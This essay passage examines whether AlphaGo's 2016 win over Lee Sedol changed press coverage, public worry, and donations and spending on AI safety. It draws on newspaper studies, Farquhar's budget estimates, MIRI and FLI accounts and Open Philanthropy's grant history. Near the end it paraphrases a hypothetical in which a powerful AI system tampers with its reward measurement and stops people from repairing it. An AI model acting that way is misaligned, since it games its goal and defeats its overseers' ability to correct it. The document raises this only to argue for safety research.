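Several later studies cover the years on both sides of March 2016, although none was designed with AlphaGo in mind. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five American papers for articles that mentioned artificial intelligence between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485 and analysed a sample of 399 in which each year had the same share as in the full set, so the number of sampled articles per year is a rough measure of coverage. The yearly numbers below are calculated from the counts and percentages they give for each year's main topic.

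| Year | Articles in the sample | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 8 | |
| 2014 | 10 | × 1.3 |
| 2015 | 24 | × 2.4 |
| 2016 | 67 | × 2.8 |
| 2017 | 123 | × 1.8 |
| 2018 (to mid-September) | 142 | × 1.6 at a full-year rate |

Coverage more than doubled in 2015, the year of the open letter and Musk's gift, before the public had heard of AlphaGo. It grew a little faster in 2016. The match must have contributed some of the extra articles, but reports of the games would have stopped by the summer, and coverage nearly doubled again in 2017. Either the match started a lasting interest in AI or it was one story in a boom that was already under way. Yearly counts can't show which is right, though the jump in 2015 makes the second more likely.

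Worry is harder to follow in this study. The share of articles that touched on AI as a threat peaked in 2018, and the share that touched on ethics rose from 8% in 2017 to 27% in 2018, both long after Lee Sedol's defeat. Chuan and colleagues also scored how specifically each article discussed the risks it mentioned. Threats to human existence and AI running out of control scored low, while misuse, lost jobs and privacy scored high. When these newspapers mentioned the dangers that concern AI safety researchers, they tended to do so in passing.

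Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, used software to sort 3,098 articles into 14 groups by their vocabulary. The articles appeared in The New York Times, The Guardian, *Wired* and *Gizmodo* between January 2010 and May 2021. The number of articles nearly quadrupled between 2010 and 2015 and kept rising to a peak in 2018. Only 100 articles fell into the group about games, which includes chess and poker as well as Go. Some reports on AlphaGo were probably grouped under research instead, but the games themselves seem to have made up a small part of these outlets' AI coverage.

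The articles about games also expressed unusually little worry about risk. Nguyen and Hekman searched the whole collection for four kinds of risk. Surveillance came up in 3% of the games articles, against 24% of all articles, and biased data in 11% against 30%. But loss of control was not one of the four, so an article that presented AlphaGo as a step towards a machine nobody could switch off would have counted as free of risk unless it also mentioned something like privacy or hacking. Nguyen and Hekman found that the tone of AI coverage became more critical over the decade, but "bias", one of the most common negative words, is a different complaint from Bostrom's.

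Articles about AI risk of any kind were still rare in The Wall Street Journal in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's match. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, puts them at 0.31% of the newspaper's articles that year and 7.70% in 2025, with the steepest rise after 2022. Shen used a broad definition that covered any article containing both a term for AI and a word such as "risk", "fear" or "crisis", so a story about a risky investment in an AI company could qualify.

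Other work covers periods too long to show whether coverage changed around March 2016. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024) cites a study by Garvey and Maskal that found mostly positive coverage of AI between 1956 and 2018, but a few unusual months in 2016 would barely affect a finding about six decades of news.

Nobody seems to have compared the monthly number of press articles about AI before and after AlphaGo's victory, or measured how often loss of control came up in the press in the rest of 2016. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) makes the monthly comparison for a later event, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The outlets in its sample published an average of 132 articles about AI a month in the six months before the release and 842 a month afterwards. Capability news can clearly greatly increase coverage, at least when readers can try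 the new system themselves.

The press results therefore support the ideas-and-endorsement explanation only slightly. Articles multiplied, as that explanation predicts, and the more critical tone that researchers later found seems to have come mostly after 2016 and had a lot to do with bias, privacy and ethics. But all of these studies could have missed a rise in fear that lasted until the summer of 2016.

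### Searches, polls and interviews

Google Trends tracks the popularity of a search week by week. Jebari, Vartanova and Strimling, in *Was AlphaGo Asia's "Sputnik Moment"?*, observed that four of the five places with the greatest interest in AI, judged by Google searches, were in East Asia. They suspected the match was the reason. To check, they compared countries where many people had searched for "AlphaGo" with countries where few had. Searches about AI jumped at the time of the match in the first group but not in the second. Searches about machine learning showed a similar pattern.

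The jump is not very surprising, since people who looked up AlphaGo would probably look up AI too. The lack of change in the other countries matters more for the 2014–2015 wave, which was largely American and British. Lower interest in Go in the United States and Britain suggests that they were among these countries. If so, the match did not noticeably raise curiosity about AI, let alone fear of it, where most of AI safety's donors and researchers lived.

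It is a rough measure, though. *Google Trends Data*, a note on the OECD's AI website, explains that the tool works from a sample of searches and groups different spellings and languages under one topic. This allows comparisons between countries, but the results show relative popularity, not the number of searches, so a modest rise can be hard to see next to a bigger peak. Jebari and colleagues left out China because so few people there use Google, and they looked at interest in AI in general. No published series for "AI safety" seems to cover these months, and the phrase was probably too rare in 2016 for a sample of searches to reveal much.

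A poll that asked the same question before and after the match would be better evidence than either searches or newspapers. Fast and Horvitz wrote that polls about AI were recent and that nobody had repeated them over time. (They still say that the polls show "increasing existential fear", which a single poll cannot do.)

A British Science Association survey released in the week the match ended found that 36% of the public feared AI would destroy humanity and 60% feared it would take over jobs, according to *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, an article for FLI (Conn, 2016). The pollsters probably asked most of their questions before the last game, so the figures are closer to a baseline than to a reaction. Fast and Horvitz cite what looks like the same survey but date it to 2015. If they are the same, anyone who treated them as separate polls would conclude that fear had hardly changed, but only by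 comparing a survey with itself. A 2017 Pew survey, which Chuan and colleagues mention, asked a different question in a different country and found Americans more worried than enthusiastic about machines doing many human jobs.

The best evidence that the match frightened people comes from *Us vs. Them* (2017), which reports interviews with 22 people about their experience of the match. The participants talked about AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human, and dreaded that it might come back to them as a threat to their existence. This is close to how the public should react if the capability explanation is right. But 22 interviews can't show how common the feeling was, and the researchers were looking for fear, because they had set out to study technophobia.

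The match was most likely to have such an effect in South Korea. Maeng (2018), in *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society*, describes huge and unprecedented interest in AI after Lee's defeat, and Conn mentions news reports that many South Koreans had become more afraid of it. Lee was a national hero, and he lost in Seoul at a game with a long history in Korea. The reaction shows that capability news can provoke a strong response across a whole country, but an American donor had no such attachment to Go or to Lee.

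### What experts said that week

The physicist Marcelo Gleiser complained in a column after the match that the result was "in the news everywhere, with near-apocalyptic hubris" (*Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*). On 12 March, the day of AlphaGo's third win, Le Roux reported for AFP that experts thought the result highlighted the need to keep AI under human control (*Rise of the Machines*, 2016).

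The strongest statement in the AFP story came from Stuart Russell, who said that unexpectedly fast progress "makes the question of the long-term outcome more urgent". He called for a new discipline of research to keep increasingly powerful systems completely under human control. Russell had been warning about AI in public since the article he wrote with Hawking in May 2014, so his concern predated AlphaGo, but by his own account AlphaGo made it more pressing. This is the effect that the capability explanation describes, though Russell already accepted the argument.

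Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, mostly restated his position. He told AFP that the match was not the beginning of the end of humanity, at least if people decided to aim for safe AI and not just highly capable AI. He thought such victories were symbols that soon become commonplace. He compared them to the peaks of waves and said "it is the underlying flood we should be watching". Someone who thinks this way has little reason to react to any one result.

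The story also repeated an earlier warning from Hawking. It is hard to say which explanation an article like this supports, because the match prompted it but the people and quotations that made it about danger came largely from the earlier wave of concern. Without that wave, a reporter might have asked only Go players and computer scientists, and some computer scientists saw nothing to fear. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI specialist in Paris, told AFP that he didn't see "why we would speak about fears" and that the result raised hopes for health and space exploration.

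FLI collected comments on the first game from three AI researchers who had also discussed the win over Fan Hui in January. Bart Selman of Cornell, who had chaired the 2009 panel on AI's future with Horvitz, said that progress was "clearly accelerating". Russell called the win further evidence that the core techniques of deep learning were surprisingly powerful. Francesca Rossi said that in real life people and machines would need to cooperate rather than compete. None of them mentioned loss of control in the comments Conn printed, although FLI exists partly to address that risk. But they were answering a question about progress in AI, so we can infer little from the omission.

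Russell was more specific in Conn's article of 22 March. Researchers had assumed that a strong Go program would have to divide the board into separate parts, as human players do, and then put the parts back together. Russell had hoped for such a program because an AI system in the real world would probably have to work in a similar way. AlphaGo won without doing this, and Russell concluded that existing methods might be stronger than he and others had thought. He added that he was glad AlphaGo had not won 5-0.

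Victoria Krakovna, a machine learning researcher and one of FLI's founders, drew the most worrying conclusion from this. She said that if DeepMind could make such a large advance by combining existing components, fewer new breakthroughs might remain before general AI than people had believed. The result changed her view of how close general AI might be, but she had helped to found FLI two years earlier. Neither she nor Russell could be newly concerned about AI risk, as we would expect if concern was already saturated.

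Other commentators used the match to discuss problems besides losing control of AI. Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist at Bristol, explained in *Computer's Go victory reminds us that we need to question our reliance* (2016) that most of AlphaGo's learning components were general-purpose, so people should expect to see them in other products. He did not think this kind of technology threatened human existence, but he worried about systems that learn from people's behaviour online and nudge them towards a click or a purchase. He said such concerns were "not specifically related to AlphaGo". Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist at Columbia, told Conn that stirring up fear about future AI distracts people from today's problems with bias, security and privacy.

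Some researchers later said that the match had changed their work, but no one in these articles reported starting to worry about loss of control because of it. MIRI had been working on the problem for longer than almost anyone, yet its first newsletter after the match gave the result in one line, recommended a website's commentary on the games and noted that South Korea was responding by funding AI. It did not discuss what the result meant for MIRI's own work, though that may only reflect the format, since other news items also got about a line. The next item linked to a report that the head of "moonshots" at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, had rejected concerns about AI risk.

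## Spending on AI safety, 2014 to 2017

Money is harder to track than newspaper articles because people record it at different stages, such as when it is donated, awarded or spent. For example, Musk's gift of January 2015 supported some researchers until 2018. If AlphaGo changed donors' minds in March 2016, donations and grant awards should have risen first and spending later, but the most widely used figures for these years measure spending.

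### Farquhar's estimates

In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar added up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. He tried to count money when the work happened, not when a donor promised it.

| Year | Spending ($m) | Change ($m) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.75 | | |
| 2015 | 3.28 | +1.53 | × 1.9 |
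| 2016 | 6.56 | +3.28 | × 2.0 |
| 2017 (forecast) | 9.09 | +2.53 | × 1.4 |

Spending on AI safety doubled in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, after nearly doubling in 2015. The growth factor is a fairer measure than the dollars added, since a field that doubles every year adds more dollars each time even though its growth rate stays the same. By that measure, spending did not clearly accelerate in 2016.

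The 2017 figure is a forecast from February of that year. Farquhar left out a second round of FLI grants and a new centre under Yoshua Bengio, though he knew both were coming, so the drop to 1.4 is not good evidence of a slowdown. We also can't use the forecast to tell whether the match had a delayed effect.

The same article gives a second forecast for 2017, of $10.5 million. Most of the difference comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches reasoning skills to people in the field and others. Farquhar had no budget figure for CFAR, so he left it out of his table but assumed $1 million for his charts. Adding that $1 million brings the first forecast to $10.1 million, and the remaining $0.4 million has no obvious explanation. Comparing the higher forecast with the 2016 total would exaggerate the growth, because the 2016 total includes only $40,000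 for CFAR, which had spent $920,000 in 2015.

The figures for companies are the least reliable. Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much of their time, or their colleagues' time, went on safety, and multiplied the answer by a guessed cost of $300,000 per person per year. He counted half a researcher's time at Google Brain, one of Google's AI teams, as $150,000. He entered the same amount for OpenAI in 2015, although its founders announced it only that December. His $1 million figure for DeepMind in 2016 equals just over three full-time researchers, but he says most of its safety team arrived right at the end of the year. If so, DeepMind spent well under $1 million in 2016, and part of the growth recorded for that year belongs to 2017.

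Differences in pay also distort the spending trend. Several researchers moved from non-profits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where employing them cost far more. Farquhar warns that these moves raised spending significantly but may have had a smaller effect on output.

His estimates also leave out mainstream computer science, such as work on verifying that software does what it should. They would therefore miss a machine learning researcher who turned to such problems because of AlphaGo but did not join the AI safety community. At least one change in mainstream funding has a known cause, however. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) reports that an official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell partly because of FLI's 2015 open letter, and that Russell then argued for similar language on safety in one of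 the agency's calls for proposals. The ideas-and-endorsement explanation would predict this.

### Where the growth of 2016 came from

Farquhar's category totals show what grew in 2016, and his figures for individual organisations let readers separate out the grants that FLI had awarded in 2015. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Kind of work | Rise in 2016 ($m) | From FLI's 2015 grants | From everything else |
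|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, academic | 1.22 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| Technical, industry | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Strategy | 0.57 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Technical, non-profit | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Ethics (0.19) and outreach (0.17) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Rationality | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total | 3.28 | 2.17 | 1.11 |

About two thirds of the rise came from grants that FLI had announced eight months before the match. These grants account for nearly all the academic technical work and most of the growth in strategy, which means research on how society should handle advanced AI. FLI's largest award, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a strategy centre at Oxford, and the centre's budget grew by $0.37 million in 2016. The rest of FHI's budget shrank by $0.1 million, which is why the last column is negative.

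(There are two slips in the article. It says that strategy budgets grew by about 20%, but its own table has them growing by 61%. The labels for ethics and outreach also seem to have been swapped. This hardly matters for 2016, but it turns $1.1 million of ethics research forecast for 2017 into outreach.)

Industry spending is the only large part of the increase that FLI's grants don't explain. DeepMind accounts for $0.6 million of the increase and OpenAI for $0.3 million. OpenAI's spending rose because 2016 was its first full year. DeepMind's new safety researchers are therefore the largest part of the increase that could have resulted from a decision made after Lee Sedol lost. But DeepMind had known since 2015 how strong AlphaGo was, so it didn't need to wait for the match.

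Excluding the industry estimates and FLI's grants, spending rose from $1.75 million in 2014 to $2.45 million in 2015 and $2.66 million in 2016. It grew 40% in the year before the match and 9% in the year of the match, so the organisations that already existed were not suddenly spending much more.

### When grantees spent FLI's money

The FLI grants show how spending can lag behind funding decisions. Many of the projects ran for three years on about $60,000 a year, according to Open Philanthropy, and FLI paid for most of them through a series of one-year grants. A choice made in the summer of 2015 thus determined spending well into 2017, regardless of how AlphaGo's match in Seoul turned out.

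Farquhar did not know when each team spent its money, so he assumed that each spent nothing in 2015, 37% of its award in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the remaining 32% later. Russell's award of $342,727, for example, counted as $0.13 million of spending in 2016. About $1.8 million of the 2016 total comes from applying this formula to a list of awards, so more than half of that year's growth is modelled rather than observed.

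Farquhar's percentages seem to come from the accounts of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on research grants, according to its *2015 Annual Report* (2016). That is about $2.6 million, or 37% of the $7 million awarded. In 2016 it spent $2.6 million, 84% of it on research, according to its *2016 Annual Report* (2017). That is about $2.2 million, or 31%. Farquhar gives the same percentages, but a year later. He seems to have shifted FLI's payments to allow for the months that money takes to get through a university.

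Some delay between FLI paying the money and the teams spending it is reasonable, but a whole year is probably too long. The projects had been running for a year and a half by April 2017, so they must have started around October 2015. If the teams had spent the money in the year FLI paid it, the field would have spent about $5.1 million in 2015, 2.9 times the previous year's total, and $6.3 million in 2016, 1.2 times the 2015 total. The true figures are presumably between these and the ones in Farquhar's table, which makes growth in 2016, the year of the match, look less remarkable than the table suggests.

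The tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* list FLI's total expenses for 2015 as $1.7 million, $1.2 million less than the annual report. FLI made its grants through a fund managed by another charity, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so some payments may not have gone through its own books. The two records agree to within about $0.1 million for 2016 and 2017. Either way, FLI was paying researchers before the public had heard of AlphaGo.

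### What MIRI's and FLI's donors did

Donations are a better test than spending because a donor worried by the news can give the same day. MIRI is the most useful case because it had been raising money for this cause alone for years. Its tax returns, collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, can also be used to check Farquhar's figures.

| Year | Donations to MIRI ($m) | MIRI's spending ($m) | Farquhar's figure for that spending ($m) |
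|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1.24 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 2.28 | 1.76 | 1.75 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.12 | 2.00 (forecast) |

Farquhar's estimate for MIRI, which made up over a quarter of his total for 2016, was almost exactly right. This makes his figures for the non-profits more credible, but it doesn't make the industry guesses more reliable.

Donations to MIRI rose by 28% in 2015 and by 44% in 2016, the year of AlphaGo's victory, but most of the 2016 increase was $500,000 from Open Philanthropy, a new donor to MIRI. Without it, donations grew by only 12%, less than half the 2015 rate. Saturation could explain why MIRI's existing supporters did not give much more, but it explains the lack of other new donors less well. If the match had made many viewers afraid of losing control of AI, a few might have looked for an organisation working on the problem.

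The big jump came in 2017, when donations more than doubled. This increase had more direct causes than a delayed response to AlphaGo. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum among MIRI's major donors that year, when cryptocurrency prices were rising sharply. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. MIRI (2017) reported that a year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from 358 donors, including matching funds from a separate challenge. Some of these donors may have had AlphaGo in mind, but newly rich cryptocurrency investors would have had more to give in 2017 even without it.

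MIRI's accounts also show that spending can lag behind donations by years. In 2017 MIRI spent only about a third as much as it received, and its annual spending did not exceed its 2017 donations until 2019. Dating the surge in support by spending alone would therefore place it two years late.

FLI's donor figures offer slightly more support for the capability explanation. FLI received 103 donations in 2015, 143 in 2016 and 160 in 2017, according to its annual reports, and the number of people giving at least $5,000 rose from four to eight in 2016. But these numbers are very small, and FLI had also begun a campaign against nuclear weapons, which may have attracted some of the new donors. FLI's president, Max Tegmark, did not mention AlphaGo in his review of 2016 at the front of that year's report.

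### Open Philanthropy's awards

One funder did give far more after the match. The figures below count Open Philanthropy's grants by date of award and FLI's by date of payment. The rows overlap because Open Philanthropy's 2015 award went to FLI's grants programme.

| $ million | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, awards for AI risk | 1.19 | 6.56 | 43.2 |
| Its largest single award | 1.19 (FLI) | 5.56 (Center for Human-Compatible AI) | 30.0 (OpenAI) |
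| Its other awards | 0 | 1.01 | 13.2 |
| FLI, payments to researchers | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Open Philanthropy's total for 2016 is identical to Farquhar's total for the whole field, which might make one suspect that somebody had copied one from the other. The grants themselves rule this out. A list that riceissa (2017) compiled has five awards for AI risk in 2016:

- $264,525 in June to the economist Robin Hanson at George Mason University
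- $5,555,550 in August to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's new research centre at Berkeley
- $500,000 in August to MIRI
- $199,000 in November to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group
- $32,000 in December to AI Impacts, which studies the likely effects of human-level AI

The amounts add up to $6.55 million, or $6.56 million after Open Philanthropy later increased Hanson's grant to $277,435. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, also lists the two largest amounts in its *Grants Database*.

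Farquhar's total matches Open Philanthropy's by coincidence. He put the Berkeley centre's 2016 spending at $50,000 because it was just getting started, while the centre's entire multi-year award makes up 85% of Open Philanthropy's total. Adding the two totals would count some of the same work twice.

The total also depends on how Open Philanthropy labelled its grants. In March 2016 it gave FLI $100,000, which it filed under global catastrophic risks in general. It filed two grants to CFAR that year, worth $1.34 million, under "rationality improvement". Including all three would raise the 2016 total to $8.0 million. Only the FLI grant dates from the month of the match, and Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute General Support* gives FLI's past work as the reason for it.

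The 2017 figure needs even more care. The grants on riceissa's list had reached $36.0 million by July and came to about $43.2 million for the full year. Most of that was a $30 million award to OpenAI in March. Even without that award, the total doubled from 2016. But a month before the award, Farquhar forecast that OpenAI would spend just $0.45 million on safety in 2017. The $30 million was a general grant to a company that mostly builds AI, so it can't be counted as $30 million of safety research, and neither figure is a good estimate of the other.

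Open Philanthropy named AI risk as a priority in March 2015, a year before the match, so it might have made the same grants on the same dates if Lee Sedol had beaten AlphaGo. Its awards still appear to be the best evidence in these records that AlphaGo brought in money. They were more than five times as large in 2016 as in 2015, and all five of the grants counted as AI risk came after the match, the first within three months and the largest within five.

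## How Open Philanthropy came to make AI risk a priority

Those grants came after the match, but Open Philanthropy's staff had started looking into AI risk more than two years before it. They published a good deal about their thinking along the way, and their posts show how highly they ranked AI risk before anyone outside DeepMind had heard of AlphaGo, and the reasons they gave.

Open Philanthropy began as a project of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started in 2007. Open Philanthropy judges a cause by its importance, how little others are doing about it, and whether money could make a difference. It weighed AI risk against other global catastrophic risks, which are dangers serious enough to change humanity's long-term future, and against unrelated causes such as criminal justice reform.

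| Date | Where AI risk stood | Main reasons given at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | Third among the leading catastrophic risks, with staff disagreeing | High stakes, little existing work, no rigorous public case against worrying |
| October 2014 | A possible contender, behind biosecurity and geoengineering | None, as the investigation was unfinished |
| March 2015 | "Highly important", but still behind biosecurity | The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter |
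| September 2015 | Joint top priority among catastrophic risks, with biosecurity | Growing interest in the field and a growing number of projects |
| April–May 2016 | A major priority, with a bigger bet of senior staff time than any other cause | A real chance of transformative AI within 20 years, useful work to do, few other funders |

Most of AI risk's rise as a priority at Open Philanthropy came before the public heard of AlphaGo in January 2016. The September 2015 post came out less than three weeks before AlphaGo's private match against Fan Hui, so nobody at DeepMind could have told Open Philanthropy the result before the post was published.

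### The missing experts

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007 from MIRI supporters, and he found the basic logic plausible. In September 2016 he explained in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* why he had stayed sceptical for years anyway. His main reason was that nobody with relevant expertise seemed to endorse MIRI's views. He assumed that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them.

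In 2012 Karnofsky put forward a possible counterargument to MIRI's worry about agents, which choose actions in pursuit of a goal and carry them out. He thought people might build tools instead. A route planner, for example, shows a driver some routes and waits for the driver to pick one. If powerful AI worked like that, and people could see how it reached its answers, there would be much less reason to fear losing control of it.

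He began to doubt his assumption about the experts after moving to San Francisco in 2013, where he met more people who worked on machine learning. He got the impression that their colleagues mostly had no particular reason for dismissing the risk. They weren't interested, or they were afraid of looking unserious.

The foundation's first investigation started in January 2014 and included conversations with several AI researchers, among them Stuart Russell. In a post that June, *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger wrote that he would normally defer to the majority of experts, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, but that he hadn't seen credible researchers defend that view rigorously in public. Karnofsky added a note that he thought the cause a good deal more promising than Berger did. Staff were trying to find out whether experts had good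 reason to think nothing needed doing yet, or whether useful work was going undone. Karnofsky guessed the latter and hoped to make AI risk a priority.

He wrote this shortly before *Superintelligence* came out, so his interest did not begin with the book. The note also shows, without hindsight, that the foundation was holding back because it wanted to know what experts thought and why. An impressive new AI system would have done little to answer that.

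### The book's reception and the conference

Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that his "most dramatic update" came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before its release and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it got a lot of favourable attention, and Russell agreed that giving AI systems the right values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read did not convince him, and none of the AI researchers he came across used his own argument about tools and agents.

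This resembles the account by Peter, the investor and blogger who thought the book made it respectable to voice concern. But Karnofsky also concluded from the book's reception that if the best replies to a widely read book were weak, the experts probably had no better ones.

The record from the time only partly supports the word "dramatic". Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Update on Open Philanthropy Project* on 30 October, months after the book appeared, that biosecurity and geoengineering were the leading candidates and that AI risk was one of several causes still under study. Perhaps his own view had moved faster than the foundation's ranking. Staff also paused the investigation at some point before January to see what experts would say at the Puerto Rico conference. Still, the claim that the book's reception mattered most comes from an account written two years later, and the October post doesn't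 mention it.

The evidence for the Puerto Rico conference is better because it was written at the time. Howie Lempel, who led Open Philanthropy's work on catastrophic risks, attended on its behalf, as did Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning who advised it. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy called the conference "a major update". Staff explained that the open letter had made it fairly clear that a wide range of people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and thought useful research could begin, and they cited no new AI result.

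GiveWell's staff knew that the letter was vague. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*, which GiveWell published in August 2015, considered what the signatories might have meant. If they wanted research on losing control of AI, that was a reason to take the problem seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then the people best placed to examine the problem weren't doing so, which was also a reason for concern. The signatories' actual beliefs therefore can't have mattered much to the foundation. The letter seems to have persuaded staff less as an endorsement of Bostrom than as a sign that experts had no decisive objection. Karnofsky later said much the same, and added that he had also relied on reports from the conference.

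### From Musk's gift to a specialist

Open Philanthropy looks for neglected causes, so Musk's $10 million donation could have been a reason to stay out. In March 2015, staff were unsure what would be left for them to fund, and Karnofsky wondered whether the events that had convinced him had convinced so many others that the cause was no longer a good use of money.

Lempel read the first-round applications to the FLI grants competition with help from Dario Amodei, another technical adviser, and Open Philanthropy concluded that $6 million from Musk would not cover all the promising ones. Around May it told FLI to expect at least $1 million. According to Open Philanthropy, staff settled on $1,186,000 at the review meeting in late June because that was enough to fund every proposal the panel had judged among the strongest. They also wanted the field's first formal competition to go well so that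 good academics wouldn't be discouraged.

On 17 September 2015 GiveWell reported that the foundation had raised the priority of AI risk since making the grant. In March staff had thought the field too small to occupy a full-time specialist, but they now thought it might need one because interest and the number of projects were growing quickly. They had hired a contractor, Daniel Dewey, to study the field in more depth, with the possibility of a permanent job. Dewey was a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had helped run the FLI competition.

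These decisions fit the ideas-and-endorsement explanation well. A book's reception, a conference and a letter changed the foundation's view of expert opinion, and then a Musk-funded grants competition showed it where it could give its own money. In September the foundation also cited the growth of concern about AI, not new AI capabilities.

### What progress in AI contributed

Karnofsky's 2016 account also contains some of the best evidence for the capability explanation. He wrote that he had changed his mind between 2012 and 2015 partly because of what he had learned about deep learning and reinforcement learning, and the rising excitement about both.

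Reinforcement learning uses trial and reward to train a system to pursue a goal, as when AlphaGo played against itself. This led Karnofsky to think that an effective agent might be much easier to build than an effective tool. Deep learning also undermined his hope that people would understand how an AI reached its answers. A large neural network's answer depends on a huge number of learned numerical settings, and nobody can simply read the reasons from them. He had always accepted both possibilities, but thought them unlikely until he saw how the field was developing.

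Progress in AI had weakened Karnofsky's own objection to the case for worry. This links AI progress to fear of losing control more directly than Ó hÉigeartaigh's explanation of the Puerto Rico conference, which was mostly about jobs, self-driving cars and weapons. AlphaGo played no part in Karnofsky's change of view, and he didn't name any other single result. He attributed the change partly to other people's excitement, so he was relying in part on what researchers thought of the methods.

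His account suggests that "capability news" can mean two different things. A single milestone, such as a champion's defeat, might shock a donor into acting. Accumulated progress works more slowly, as when someone learns over a year or two that similar methods can recognise photographs, transcribe speech and play dozens of video games. These results need not be alarming individually, but together they suggest that the methods are general and that more abilities will follow. Someone who already believes this will probably see even a famous success as more of the same.

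If accumulated progress in AI influenced Karnofsky, the capability explanation could be partly right about him even though AlphaGo's victory changed nothing. But this version is harder to test because it doesn't predict a reaction on any particular date.

Karnofsky also said that during 2015 he changed his mind significantly about how soon transformative AI might arrive. The published statements don't show how far he moved. In August 2015 staff wrote that the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and in May 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. The two views are compatible, since a 10% chance that it arrives within 20 years leaves a 90% chance that it takes longer.

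The change affected the foundation's decision, though. Karnofsky had once given a lot of weight to the argument that early safety research would be useless, because AI would work quite differently by the time it became dangerous. That argument is weaker if dangerous systems might be only 20 years away. Without the 10% estimate, he wrote, AI risk would probably still have been one of the foundation's causes, but not such a high priority.

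### How the 2016 posts treat AlphaGo

On 23 February 2016 Open Philanthropy announced that its annual review and plan would be late. It had published the previous year's plans in March. The match in Seoul didn't begin until 9 March, so the match can't have caused the delay. But the delay is part of the reason the decision to make AI risk a major priority became public after the match.

In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, published on 29 April, Karnofsky (2016) attributed the decision to prioritize AI risk to investigations "over the last few months" and did not mention AlphaGo. Dewey would work on AI risk full-time, and Karnofsky and his colleague Nick Beckstead would each give it a lot of their time. The plan set targets of at least $10 million in grants for biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but none for AI risk, where the main aim was to prepare for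 later grants.

AlphaGo does appear in the first of two posts from 6 May. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, included a list by Dewey of recent progress in AI, with four entries:

- Image recognition, where the best system's error rate on a standard test fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below the 5.1% of a trained human
- Speech recognition, where error rates had fallen sharply and one system had beaten trained humans on three of four tests
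- Go, with AlphaGo's wins over Fan Hui and Lee Sedol
- The spread of deep learning to new tasks, such as Atari games, translation and describing pictures

Dewey chose examples that, according to the foundation's advisers, had impressed or surprised academic AI researchers. He left out self-driving cars and the computer that won *Jeopardy!*, which impressed outsiders more. AlphaGo met this criterion, but only its entry has a caveat about whether the result was a surprise, where it is described as "debatable" given how much money and hardware had gone into the program. Brundage had made the same argument before the match.

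Without the entry on Go, the list would still support Karnofsky's conclusion that deep learning might be broadly applicable, and the other entries all describe work from 2015 or earlier. He mentioned AlphaGo only once more, in an aside, as an example of a program whose play commentators had called creative. He suggested that creativity may not be much of an obstacle for a system that understands its problem and can judge possible solutions.

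The other post, Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made the case for spending time and money on AI risk. His example of how a system might go wrong was DeepMind's Atari player, which learns to get the highest score it can. That is harmless in a video game, but a far more capable system with access to the real world might get the highest possible reward by tampering with whatever measures the reward and then stopping anyone from repairing the damage. AlphaGo also learned partly through reinforcement learning and was far more famous by then, but the main text of the post doesn't mention it.

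Karnofsky's September 2016 account does not mention AlphaGo, Go or DeepMind, partly because he was mainly explaining how his mind had changed between 2012 and 2015. But he continued the story through to the May posts, and he attributed the cause's growing appeal to developments in 2015: his new view of timing, the FLI grant and Dewey's study of the field. If the match had been an important further reason, this would have been a natural place to say so.

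### Where AlphaGo could still have mattered

If AlphaGo had an influence that the posts don't record, it was most likely on the estimate of at least 10%. Karnofsky looked at surveys of AI researchers, but gave them little weight because most respondents seemed to have answered off the top of their heads. He relied more on long discussions with Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah, three machine learning researchers who were also close friends. They and three others had spent several months listing the kinds of reasoning that AI still couldn't do and asking how many breakthroughs it would take to fix this. Together, their views suggested a chance of at least 10%.

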